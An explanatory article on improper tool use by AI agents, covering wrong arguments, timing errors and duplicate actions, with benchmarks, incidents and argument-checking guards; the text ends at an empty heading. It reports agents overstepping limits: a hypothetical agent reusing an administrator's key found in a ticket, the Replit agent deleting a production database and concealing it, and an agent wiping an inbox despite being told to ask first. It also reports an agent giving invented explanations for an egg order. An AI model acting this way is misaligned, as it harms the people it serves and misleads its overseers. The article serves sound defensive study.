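# Improper tool use by AI agents: wrong arguments, wrong timing and repeated actions

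## What counts as improper tool use

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool can be almost any software with a name and some inputs, such as a web search, a database query, or a function that sends an email or moves money. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and run cloud servers, and the agent is usually authorised to use the tools it calls. It can still do harm by refunding the wrong amount, acting on an out-of-date record, or charging a customer twice because the reply to the first charge was lost.

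Programmers knew most of these errors long before language models existed. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which function runs and where its values come from. An agent instead works this out for each call, from a conversation in everyday language and the results of its earlier calls.

### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose an online shop's support agent has the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount_cents, reason). A customer paid $120 for an $80 item and a $40 item, and has returned the $40 item. The agent should issue one $40 refund.

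The model first receives the conversation so far, the shop's instructions and a schema for each tool. A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts (the values passed to it) and their types. Here the schema might require text for order_id and reason, and a whole number for amount_cents. The model then writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with stated arguments: issue_refund(order_id="1001", amount_cents=4000, reason="item returned").

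At this point no money has moved, because the call is only text. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, also describes a model that returns the code for a call and an application around it that makes the call. That application is the harness. It reads the call, compares it with the schema and sends it to the shop's payment service. A guard is any check outside the model that can stop, change or delay a call, and the handover from harness to service is a natural place for one.

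The payment service now moves $40 to the customer's card, and this change in the outside world is the effect of the call. The service sends back a result, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes either another call or a message to the customer. The agent learns of the effect only when the result arrives, so if the result gets lost, the $40 has moved without the agent knowing.

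A call like this one, which changes something outside the agent, is a write. Looking up the order is a read, which may mislead the agent but doesn't change the shop's records. Some writes are safe to repeat. Marking order 1001 as "returned" twice leaves it in the same state as marking it once, so the operation is called idempotent. The refund tool as described is not idempotent, because every run pays out another $40. The shop can fix this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat of the same refund.

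### Wrong in what, when or how many times

Tool use is improper when the agent is allowed to use the tool, but the particular call does not match what its principal wanted, what policy allows or the facts of the situation. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. For the support agent, that means the shop and, within limits the shop sets, the customer. A call can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a customer may want a $40 refund for an item that was never returned.

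Improper calls divide by three questions.

The agent asks for the wrong amount. It sends 8000 instead of 4000 because it used the price of the item the customer kept. The schema check passes because 8000 is a whole number. A person who looks quickly might also miss the error, because 8000 is a real price on the right order.

An agent can call a tool with correct arguments but at the wrong time. Suppose a shop pays refunds only after its warehouse has scanned the returned parcel in. A customer says the parcel is in the post, and the agent pays at once. The agent has acted before a precondition was met, meaning a fact that must be true at the moment of a write for the write to be correct. An agent can also make a timing error by relying on a fact that was true when it looked it up but false by the time it acted.

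Improper tool use includes repeating an action that has already succeeded. For example, an agent asks a service to pay a customer $40, and the service does, but the reply never arrives. The agent, or the harness on its behalf, sends the call again, and the customer ends up with $80.

Refunding the wrong amount and refunding twice look the same in the shop's accounts, because either way $80 went out instead of $40. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would miss both errors, since $80 is less than the $120 the customer paid. Comparing each refund with the price of the returned item would catch only the single $80 refund, and an idempotency key would catch only the repeated $40 refund. The shop needs a log of the calls as well as the totals to tell which error occurred.

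Duplicates deserve their own heading because the agent fails to account for an effect that it caused itself. They could also be classed as timing errors, since the shop no longer owed anything by the second call. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, a security vendor's guide, lists similar causes (wrong parameters, wrong context, wrong sequence) but omits repetition. A single case can also involve more than one kind of error. For example, an agent stuck in a loop of $80 refunds gets both the amount and the number of refunds wrong.

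### Failures that look the same from outside

An $80 refund on order 1001 could also come from a fault of a quite different sort.

The agent may have followed instructions planted in a customer's email or a web page, a technique known as prompt injection. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes the hijacked agent as one steered toward "someone else's objectives". In improper tool use, the agent is working on the right task and gets a step wrong without anyone steering it. A check on the refund amount might catch the bad call in both situations, but removing planted text from emails doesn't help an agent that misreads a genuine invoice.

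Overly wide permissions are a fault in the set-up that exists before the agent makes any call. If the agent needs to refund only the order under discussion but the refund tool accepts every order in the shop, the permission is too wide even if the agent never makes a mistake. Narrowing the permission limits the damage a mistake can do, but an agent confined to order 1001 can still refund the wrong item on that order.

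When a tool is broken, the agent calls it correctly but the software does the wrong thing. The service might misread 4000 as dollars, or pay the refund and then report a failure. The second fault can lead the agent to issue a duplicate refund, since it is reasonable to retry after a reported failure.

The model may also call a tool that does not exist, such as cancel_refund. The harness returns an error, so the call usually wastes a turn but has no other effect. OWASP classifies invented API endpoints (addresses at which software accepts calls) as hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible falsehoods, rather than as tool misuse.

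### Two hard cases

A tool call can be improper even when it does exactly what the user asked. Suppose a customer writes, "I sent back the $80 item, please refund it," but the warehouse record shows that the customer returned the $40 item. Refunding $80 would be improper because the customer is only one of the agent's principals, and the agent had access to a record that contradicted the request.

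Suppose a manager with authority over refunds tells the agent to return the full $120 as an apology, the agent does so, and an hour later the manager realises that the apology was meant for someone else. If nothing in the conversation or the records pointed to the slip, the mistake is the manager's, because the call matched the instruction, the policy and the facts as anyone could have known them. A message that gives one customer's name and another customer's order number is a less clear case. A workable standard is to interpret the request as a careful reader would with the available records open, and to count a call as improper if those records contradict it. Each organisation has to decide how much checking to expect before a $40 refund and before a $40,000 one.

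The other hard case is an agent that finds a credential. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $50 and sends anything larger to staff, and this time the customer did return the $80 item. The agent's refund call fails. It searches old support tickets for a workaround, finds an administrator's key that someone once pasted into one, and uses it to refund the $80. The refund is for the right amount and goes out only once, but the agent had no authority to make the call. The payment service accepted the key because it works, but that doesn't show that anyone gave it to the agent for this purpose.

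This belongs under abuse of privilege, where Sotiropoulos describes agents reusing credentials that appear in their context, their memory or a tool's response, including ones nobody meant to pass on. The distinction matters because a check on the amount would have approved this refund, while keeping administrators' keys out of support tickets would have prevented it. The case is less clear if the shop gave the agent a key for correcting addresses and that key also allows refunds. Whether a refund is improper should then depend on what the shop authorized for the task, even if the key technically allows more.

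### OWASP's category and its attackers

The closest thing to an official name for improper tool use is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", entry ASI02 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. OWASP (2025) published the list on December 9, 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Gaurav M and Goodman, in *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, wrote the first draft of the entry and posted it for review on GitHub. Their draft covers cases where the agent "is granted a legitimate, trusted tool but uses it ...", and it leaves poisoned or impersonated tools to a separate entry on supply chains. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, used release-candidate wording and added that the harmful calls stay "in policy" and within the right permissions.

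Read literally, that definition covers unintentional mistakes. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, another vendor's guide, lists prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions as causes, and only prompt injection needs an attacker. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs.

The examples focus much more on attacks. In Sotiropoulos's slides, a tool accepts the command to "clean old items", an attacker tricks the agent into treating valid records as old, and the agent deletes them and emails the data out. An agent could also misjudge which records are old without an attacker, and the records would still be lost. Of the eight examples in Gaurav M and Goodman's draft, about half could happen without an attacker, including an email summariser that can also delete messages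 and an agent that repeatedly calls an expensive service. Reviewers questioned whether some of these belonged. One asked if the email summariser was a classic permissions problem, and the reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", but one that depends on how the model uses the access it has. Another reviewer noticed that the draft lacked the plainest case, in which an agent picks up information that is wrong but not malicious, then calls the right tool with the wrong parameters, such as a false income figure in an accounting spreadsheet.

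OWASP's older taxonomy goes further. Its entry for tool misuse, T2, begins with attackers who manipulate an agent through deceptive prompts, and harm without direct malicious input falls under a different entry, on misaligned and deceptive behaviour. Similarly, the launch statement for the Top 10, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists the best-known accident of that year under "Rogue Agents". In that accident, a coding agent on the Replit platform made up a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. The concealment that followed explains the choice, but the deletion itself would fit ASI02 about as well, because the agent used access it already had.

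Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that a scheme built around adversaries still treats accidents of this kind as edge cases. Cyera has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells data-security software to address the gap, but the examples largely support it. The criticism does not apply to the whole field, since the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, counts accidental harm to users as part of agent security alongside attacks.

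### What public incidents can and cannot show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) also counted such accidents. In 188 of its 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, an AI system did harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved, as when a coding agent deleted the database of the software vendor PocketOS. The research team started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database (a public archive of AI harms), OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and practitioners' own accounts. They cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to the language model Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand.

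Some of the cases closely fit the definition of improper tool use. One user told the coding agent Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and reported that the agent moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), nearly the whole available balance, into another trading account. Because the collection also includes cases that fit badly or not at all, such as robotaxis that froze in traffic, fabricated test results and customer records exposed through a publicly accessible database, 188 is not a count of improper tool calls.

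The figures also need care. Halamish and Tokarev sort their incidents into 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, more than 188. Some incidents may be in two categories, or the categories may draw on the wider set of 344, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. The report's text also gives 19 cases of financial harm, while its chart gives 10. I trust the broad finding that agents have damaged production systems many times without an attacker's help much more than I trust any of the subtotals.

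We can't calculate the rate of improper calls from this count, because that would require the total number of calls, which nobody publishes. If the agents behind those 188 incidents had made a million calls between them, there would be one incident in roughly 5,300 calls, but with a billion calls it would be one in 5.3 million. The count also isn't the number of improper calls, since a runaway agent can make thousands of bad calls and appear in the records once.

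The numerator is unreliable too. Halamish and Tokarev say that their collection skews towards incidents dramatic enough for someone to report, and in an earlier version of their report, they add that many organisations keep quiet about failures or never notice them. Such a collection is more likely to include a deleted production database than an $80 refund for a $40 item. The customer may well say nothing, and nobody at the shop would think of reporting a small month-end discrepancy to an incident database.

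The same problem affects the trend. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise starting that December, which they attribute to companies letting coding agents work unattended. They may be right, but an increase in the number of agents at work, or in public interest in their accidents, would produce the same rise even if each agent had become more careful. To separate these explanations, someone would have to record every call, including the correct ones, and know what the right call would have been.

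## Wrong arguments in well-formed calls

If the agent leaves out order_id, or writes "forty dollars" where the schema requires a whole number, the harness rejects the call before it reaches the payment service, and the agent can correct it on its next turn. But the mistaken $80 refund for a $40 item fits the schema, so it goes through. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. The software that executes the calls catches a malformed one, but a call with a wrong value runs without an error and can spoil the steps that depend on it.

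Forcing an agent to obey the schema prevents most visible failures but few silent ones, in which a well-formed call has wrong arguments. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, wrote 300 restaurant orders, each with a known correct result, and gave them to four open models. Each model processed every order twice, once with the schema only described in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced output that fitted the schema every time in both conditions, but it got 83.0% of the orders right without enforcement and 81.3% with it, a difference well within chance. The wrong orders look ordinary. For example, when a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3-30B ordered two with avocado. Li's marking is strict (leaving out a default size counts as an error) and the menu has only seven products, so these are not error rates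 for a real restaurant.

Enforcement can even turn a visible failure into a hidden one. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 94 more of Li's 300 orders fitted the schema under enforcement, but only 13 more were correct. The model did accept fewer orders that it should have refused, such as an order for a dish containing the customer's allergen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for constrained decoding, a technique that lets a model produce only text that fits the schema. For Qwen3-8B, the share of validly formatted calls rose by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5. Two models that already wrote valid calls did not improve.

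### Five kinds of wrong argument

An agent can pick the wrong record, for example by sending order_id="1010" instead of "1001", so that $40 goes to a stranger. This mistake is easy to make when a search returns several orders with similar numbers, or when one customer has two open orders. Copying errors seem to be a smaller part of the problem. In tests by Noorain and colleagues, five open models had to choose a tool and copy in a number from the previous turn. The models made 389 errors while their earlier steps were still correct, and in every case they chose the wrong tool rather than miscopying the number.

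Copying a number gets harder when it is far back in the conversation. An ordinary agent keeps customer messages, database records and shop policy in one growing transcript, and the model has to find the right value again each time it acts. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested software that keeps a separate list of the records the agent has looked up and shows it to the model at every turn. Most of the tests also added a policy check, so the list's effect is hard to isolate. The telehealth tasks had no such check, and three models' success rates on them rose by 7.5 to 10 points. That fits the idea that agents lose track of facts they have already retrieved, although there were only 20 telehealth tasks.

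An agent can choose the right record but get the unit or size of a value wrong. If it reads $40 and sends amount_cents=40, it refunds 40 cents. If the shop's tool expected dollars instead, amount=4000 would refund $4,000. The schema accepts both calls. The name amount_cents strongly hints at the unit, whereas an argument named "amount" and described as "the refund amount" leaves the model to guess. *Agent Seer* (2026) found that inaccurate values were the most common argument fault in a system that writes test scenarios, including tool calls, from tool specifications. They were the main fault in 223 of 360 records with faulty arguments, compared with 31 for wrong types and 11 for wrong argument names. Optional arguments with ambiguous meanings were a particular problem.

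A call with the wrong scope covers too many items or runs in the wrong environment. Suppose the shop adds the tool list_returns(status), and the agent needs a list of the parcels that the warehouse has scanned in. It forgets the status filter, gets a list that includes parcels still in the post, and refunds every one. Or suppose an engineer asks the agent to try a refund on the shop's test system, and the agent sends environment="live". A call that is harmless in a test environment can do damage in a live one. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had run an agent in a test inbox for weeks. In her real inbox, it deleted everything and ignored her instruction to ask first. The agent did not confuse the two inboxes, since Yue had moved it herself, but its weeks of success in the test inbox gave her little evidence of how it would behave in the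 real one.

Sometimes the agent invents a value because it has none. A customer asks for a refund without saying why, the schema requires a reason, and the agent writes "arrived damaged". The refund amount is right, but the shop may now claim compensation from a courier who did nothing wrong. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to fill missing arguments with plausible values when they should have asked the user. The explanation given with the benchmark is that models are trained to predict a likely next word, and a made-up order number is often more likely than a question. Those models were much weaker than today's, but agents still face the same pressure to invent a value, because they can't complete a call while a required field is empty.

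A silent default is harder to see, because the wrong value does not appear in the agent's call. Suppose the shop makes amount_cents optional, and the payment service treats a missing amount as a request for a full refund. The agent sends issue_refund(order_id="1001", reason="item returned"), and the customer gets $120. Every value the agent wrote is correct. The agent shares the mistake with the tool's designer, because the agent left out the amount and the designer made a full refund the default, perhaps without describing it.

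Tool design also affects whether an error is visible. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents doing the same tasks with tools presented in different ways. When all the tools were merged into one catalogue, agents tended to send calls that the software rejected and then get stuck. Agents that had to discover the schemas tended to fail by sending wrong arguments that raised no error. A team that counts only rejected calls could therefore end up worse off after switching to the second design, even as its error count fell.

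### Gurram's injection experiment

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, planted wrong values in tool calls to find out how much damage a single one does. The agents worked with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A program intercepted the first tool call of a run before it reached the tool and replaced one important argument with a wrong one that still fitted the schema. For example, it might replace London with Manchester, substitute another patient's identifier, or shift a date by 180 days. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on.

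Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. A program marked the runs, rather than a person or language model. It worked out what the right calls would have returned, then checked which tools the agent had used, which values had actually been executed, what had changed in the simulated system, and whether the figures in the final answer came from the right result. The program's verdicts differed from those of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram checked these against the correct tool results, which supported the program's verdict in 16 cases and the annotators' in none.

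Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). This average includes many runs with no working call to corrupt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so its error rate barely changed from 95%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none failed validation, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram selected those pairs based on what happened after the alteration, so the 44.7-point increase describes that group and is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the 22.0-point increase.

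Agents rarely noticed that anything was wrong. In 286 pairs, the agent succeeded without the alteration and failed with it. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, although its original call had been correct in 152 of those. For example, an agent could ask for the weather in London, get the weather for Manchester, and continue without repeating the call. Another 39 of the 286 ended in a refusal, which may have been a sensible response to a strange result.

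At least some agents probably did try again, though. Among the pairs where the calls ran cleanly, agents solved 277 tasks without the alteration and still solved 91 of them with it. The marking program passes a run only if the right call was executed at some point.

An apparent failure to recover can also be an artefact of how the test is scored. Noorain and colleagues saw no recovery in 580 opportunities, but explain that their models could not have produced the expected answer after a first mistake, because that answer depended on numbers hidden inside the tools. Gurram's agents had a fairer chance, since the user's request usually contained the correct city or patient. They also saw a result that clashed with the call they had written, an advantage that an agent making its own mistake would lack. If an agent chose Manchester itself, the result would match its call.

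Language models did badly as judges of the same runs. A majority vote of three models put the increase in errors at only 2.5 points, with an interval that included zero. The judges compared each answer with a reference text that described the task (for example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not contain the right temperature. They marked about two thirds of the answers wrong whether or not Gurram had altered the call. A simple word-matching test did worse, showing a 3.2-point fall in errors, because an answer about the wrong city can share many words with the reference.

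Better judges that could see the right answers would surely do better, but newer models also struggle to diagnose agents' mistakes. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 attributed agent failures with only 18.15% accuracy, though this is harder than spotting that an answer is wrong.

Watching for error messages did not help either. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped the agent at its second tool or validation error. The monitor stopped 3.2% of runs with a planted value and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

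The seven models tested were already old when the results came out. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and the newest OpenAI models dated from 2025. The harness also made the tasks needlessly hard by giving agents the tools' names and purposes but not their schemas. When Gurram showed GPT-4o mini the schemas, its accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The 52.4% starting error rate is therefore a poor guide to how current agents perform, and the size of the increase may also be different for them.

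The mechanism is more likely to carry over. A valid call with the wrong patient's identifier returns a valid record, and nothing in the record shows that it belongs to the wrong patient. Even the error rate of o3-mini, the most accurate of the seven models, rose from 22.9% to 57.1%, although on only 35 pairs.

### How common argument errors are in newer models

Recent benchmarks give very different answers, mostly because they count different things.

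*PluginEval* (August 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 performed best overall. On requests that needed a tool call, it made the right call 67.60% of the time, missed the call 13.95% of the time, and got the arguments wrong 18.45% of the time. Wrong arguments made up about 57% of its failures on those requests. Half of these argument errors involved dates or times, and the rest were other wrong values or missing arguments. GPT-5.4 made fewer argument errors but missed more calls and made more unnecessary ones. Its lower argument error rate may partly reflect the missed calls, since only calls that are made can have wrong arguments.

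Wrong arguments cause a smaller share of failures on longer customer-service tasks. Uddin and colleagues attributed 20.4% of failures by Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 to wrong arguments and 70.3% to required actions that the agent never took. An agent that missed an action had typically looked up the records, met a complication such as a restriction on payment methods, and then given up or passed the customer to a person. Wrong arguments made up 20.0% of failures on retail tasks and 33.9% on airline tasks. All these agents had the extra list of records, and most also had the policy check, so the share might well be higher for agents without these aids.

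At the other extreme, *TerraBench* (2026) found wrong argument values at rates between 69.5% and 96.8%, depending on the model, in tasks that use Earth science data. Its categories overlap, so one failed task can count under wrong arguments, wrong tool and wrong final number at once. The argument errors accompanied failures at these rates but may not have caused all of them.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 507 business tasks, including refunds, and ran each one 20 times. The paper's closest category to a silent wrong argument is "wrong state update", in which a write succeeds but leaves the records in the wrong state, for example by changing the wrong record. This was the main fault in 1.9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's, compared with 27.8% of the older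 o3-pro's.

Those shares are easier to compare as a proportion of all attempts. Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of its attempts, so wrong state updates were the main fault in about 0.7% of all attempts. The figure is about 0.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 22% for o3-pro. That is a large improvement, but the true rate of wrong arguments is probably higher because each failed run gets only one label. For GPT-6 Astra, 97.0% of failures are labelled "tool usage", which covers failed lookups, unmet preconditions and poor recovery from tool errors. These could easily include lookups with a wrong order number, but Li and colleagues do not split that category by argument.

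Wrong arguments account for between a fifth and just over half of failures in the two benchmarks that clearly separate them from other errors, and neither benchmark covers the newest models. For a shop, the rate of wrong arguments per attempt matters more than their share of failures. If 0.7% of refund conversations ended in a wrong write, 10,000 conversations would produce about 70 wrong writes, few of which would trigger an error message. Benchmark tasks are often harder than a typical refund, so the real number could be much lower.

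### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On February 22, 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars and instead sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL), an account on X and a lot of freedom. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began regularly sending small amounts of this token to people who begged for money. One of them asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent him about 52 million tokens.

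One of two explanations is that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52.439 million because it misread a "raw" number from a software interface. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, attributed this theory to an X user called Branch. The mistake would be a wrong unit, like confusing cents with dollars. The arithmetic is plausible, since 52,439 tokens would have been worth between $250 and $440 at the prices reported that day, which is close to 4 SOL.

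The developer, writing as pashpashpash, gives a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because of a tool name longer than 200 characters. Normally the software prompts the agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. The developer started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it picked up its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. It then bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook the whole amount for the new purchase, and sent it all.

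Pash's account is more convincing because he could read the agent's logs and his version explains why the agent sent its entire balance. If the agent had worked out the right amount and then made an error of a factor of a thousand, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the result to equal the full balance. The decimal theory is still possible, since a misread balance would remove that coincidence, but it leaves out the lost memory that Pash describes. However, Pash is the only source for most of the details, and the publicity helped the token. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because it posted that it had tried to send "four dollars" when the man had asked for 4 SOL.

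According to Pash, the number in the call was a real, up-to-date balance in the right unit. But the agent needed the number of tokens it had just bought, which it could have found by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. The error was therefore a wrong amount caused by lost context, rather than by information that changed after the agent read it.

The reported losses vary even more than the explanations. Pash gives roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the tokens at about $441,000 when the agent sent them, while ForkLog reports $250,000 at that point and $440,000 later. These are all paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers and his own sale pushed the price down. The agent would have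 faced the same market, so $40,000 is a better guide to what it could have got by selling quickly. It had also received nearly all of the tokens for free.

A public incident record can omit all of this. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, which is labelled "AI generated", gives only the $441,000 figure and says that the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation. Neither explanation supports that, because in both the agent understood the request but got the number wrong.

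### The order of 72 eggs

A wrong argument can also have no apparent source, unlike the number in the Lobstar Wilde case. In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had never asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports, from screenshots Smith posted on X, that his shopping agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in his cart. A schema check would not have caught the error, because the product existed and four was a valid quantity.

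Smith asked the agent why. It replied that it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs. The agent then said it had added them "without any reason".

The screenshots best fit an invented value, for both the product and the quantity. Nothing in the published exchange shows a line, such as "4 apples", that the agent could have misread as "4 eggs". The photo excuse was still a reasonable guess. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving images, found that about half of strong models' failures came from misreading an image, even though the agent had otherwise used its tools correctly. The agent's first explanation may also have been invented, since it described a line that did not exist. When an agent is asked about an old mistake, it writes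 new text, which may have little to do with what produced the call. A log linking each argument to the message or record it came from would have shown at once that the eggs had no source.

According to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself. He could have noticed the eggs before he paid, but 72 of them arrived at his house.

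## Checking arguments before a call runs

A guard can check a call's arguments before the call reaches the service. The simplest guard uses only the schema. Others also use the shop's records, the conversation, a second model's assessment or a trial run. Each extra source catches errors that the schema misses, but makes the check slower or less certain.

### Schema validation and constrained decoding

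Besides specifying types, a schema for issue_refund can require all three arguments, limit reason to a short list of values, and set a range for amount_cents. If the shop sells nothing for less than a dollar, a minimum of 100 rejects the 40-cent refund that an agent requests when it enters dollars instead of cents. The harness can check this without a model, so the check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

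Validation checks a call after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding limits what the model can write in the first place. A model produces text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. *ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding as ensuring that, after every token, the text can still be completed into a valid one, so the software blocks any token that would prevent this. After "amount_cents=" the model can write a digit but not a quotation mark, which rules out "forty dollars".

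Enforcing a schema can hide failures, as it did in Li's restaurant test. If a model misses that a tool expects cents and is about to write "forty dollars", the constraint makes it write a number instead, quite possibly 40, and it gets no error message that would prompt it to recheck the schema. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists failures that still occur under the constraint, including a tax calculation that left out an optional location the model could have inferred.

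A constraint can also rule out the right answer. If a customer only wants to know the shop's opening hours, the agent may not need a tool, but a constraint that demands one of ten tool names leaves no way to decline, as *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that restricting models to a list of permitted answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one test, but cut the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's reliability from 83.6% to 60.9% on another. The restriction probably pushed the smaller model to call a tool when none fitted, even though "None" was on the list.

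Constraining the format of an agent's replies can prevent it from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traced missing tool calls to software that blocked the tokens needed to start one, without warning the developer. A support agent with this fault could send a correctly formatted message about a refund it never issued.

### Checking records and sources

A record check looks up the order and confirms that it exists and belongs to the customer. The customer's identity should come from the login session. If the agent supplies it instead, an agent that has confused two customers will give the wrong customer's ID along with that customer's order, and the check will pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authority at each call, because a working credential, such as the administrator's key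 in the old support ticket, does not prove that the agent has authority to use it.

The record check blocks a refund on order 1010 because the order belongs to another customer. It still allows a refund on the wrong order if the same customer placed both orders, and it allows an $80 refund on order 1001.

A source check traces where each value came from. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces one called ProvenanceGuard, which examines only writes and uses a language model at each of its three stages. It first checks that the tool suits the step the agent is working on. Next, it looks for evidence for each argument in the user's request and earlier tool results. The evidence doesn't have to contain the exact value, so a rent payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months at $850. Text the agent is meant to write,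 such as the body of an email, is exempt. Finally, a model that is not shown the proposed call checks whether the request would support a different action equally well. If it would, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call so that the agent can ask the user.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a model whether the agent's action was misaligned, and averaged the results over eleven models. In 148 runs where agents had mostly acted on incomplete requests, the plain question missed 44.3% of bad runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. The improvement was smaller in 62 runs of office tasks with wrong actions, from 32.4% to 18.7%. The office result is the better guide to wrong refunds because those runs include wrong values as well as wrong tools. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0% of successful office runs, compared with 31.2% for the plain question. The runs averaged about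 two steps, so these figures are weak evidence about long conversations.

Deciding how strictly to trace a value to its source is hard. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, has its checking model accept only values that appear word for word in an allowed source and reject even "obvious" defaults. That rule would reject a correct amount_cents=4000 if the order record gave the price as "$40.00". A looser rule would accept an incorrect 8000, because the record also contains an $80 item.

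*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) handles the looser rule's problem by tracing each fact that the value depends on, so that a number can't pass just because it appears somewhere. For the refund, the check links the warehouse scan to the returned item, and that item to its price. The $80 refund fails because it uses the price of an item the warehouse never scanned. The method is meant to stop attackers who plant false values, but it can also catch honest mistakes, because the same link is missing.

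### A second model as judge

A second model can check for errors in meaning that the schema does not cover. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined fixed rules with such a model. If a tool's description requires a stock ticker like AAPL, the model can reject "Apple Inc.", even though both are text. They tested this on simple calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. The checks caught every schema error and flagged no correct arguments, but caught only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning. GPT-4o was the best of the three checker models they tried, but it beat the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano by only two points.

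Judges do worse when they can't see where the right value came from. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, showed this by moving a value from the user's request into a list of eight entries returned by an earlier call. The judge saw only the first 1,000 characters of the list. When the correct entry was visible, four judges scored between 91.89 and 99.88 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means that right values always rank above wrong ones. When the correct entry was cut off and a wrong one remained visible, they scored between 39.80 and 49.03, which means they more often preferred the wrong value. A shop would see the same problem if a long order record listed the $80 item first and the harness cut off the rest.

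Showing the judge every passage that contains the proposed value is an unsafe fix, because a wrong value that occurs in the history will always have a passage that appears to support it. When Ma and colleagues tried this on 59 wrong values, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them.

Having another model read the full history and write down the expected value, without seeing the agent's call, worked much better. Given that note, all four judges scored above 98 on the hidden-entry test. Three of them also did so when given only the full history. But even with the full history, judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than values that appeared in the conversation. A guard like this would annoy customers with needless questions about defaults unless it also wrote out the reasoning for the default values.

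### Dry runs and previews

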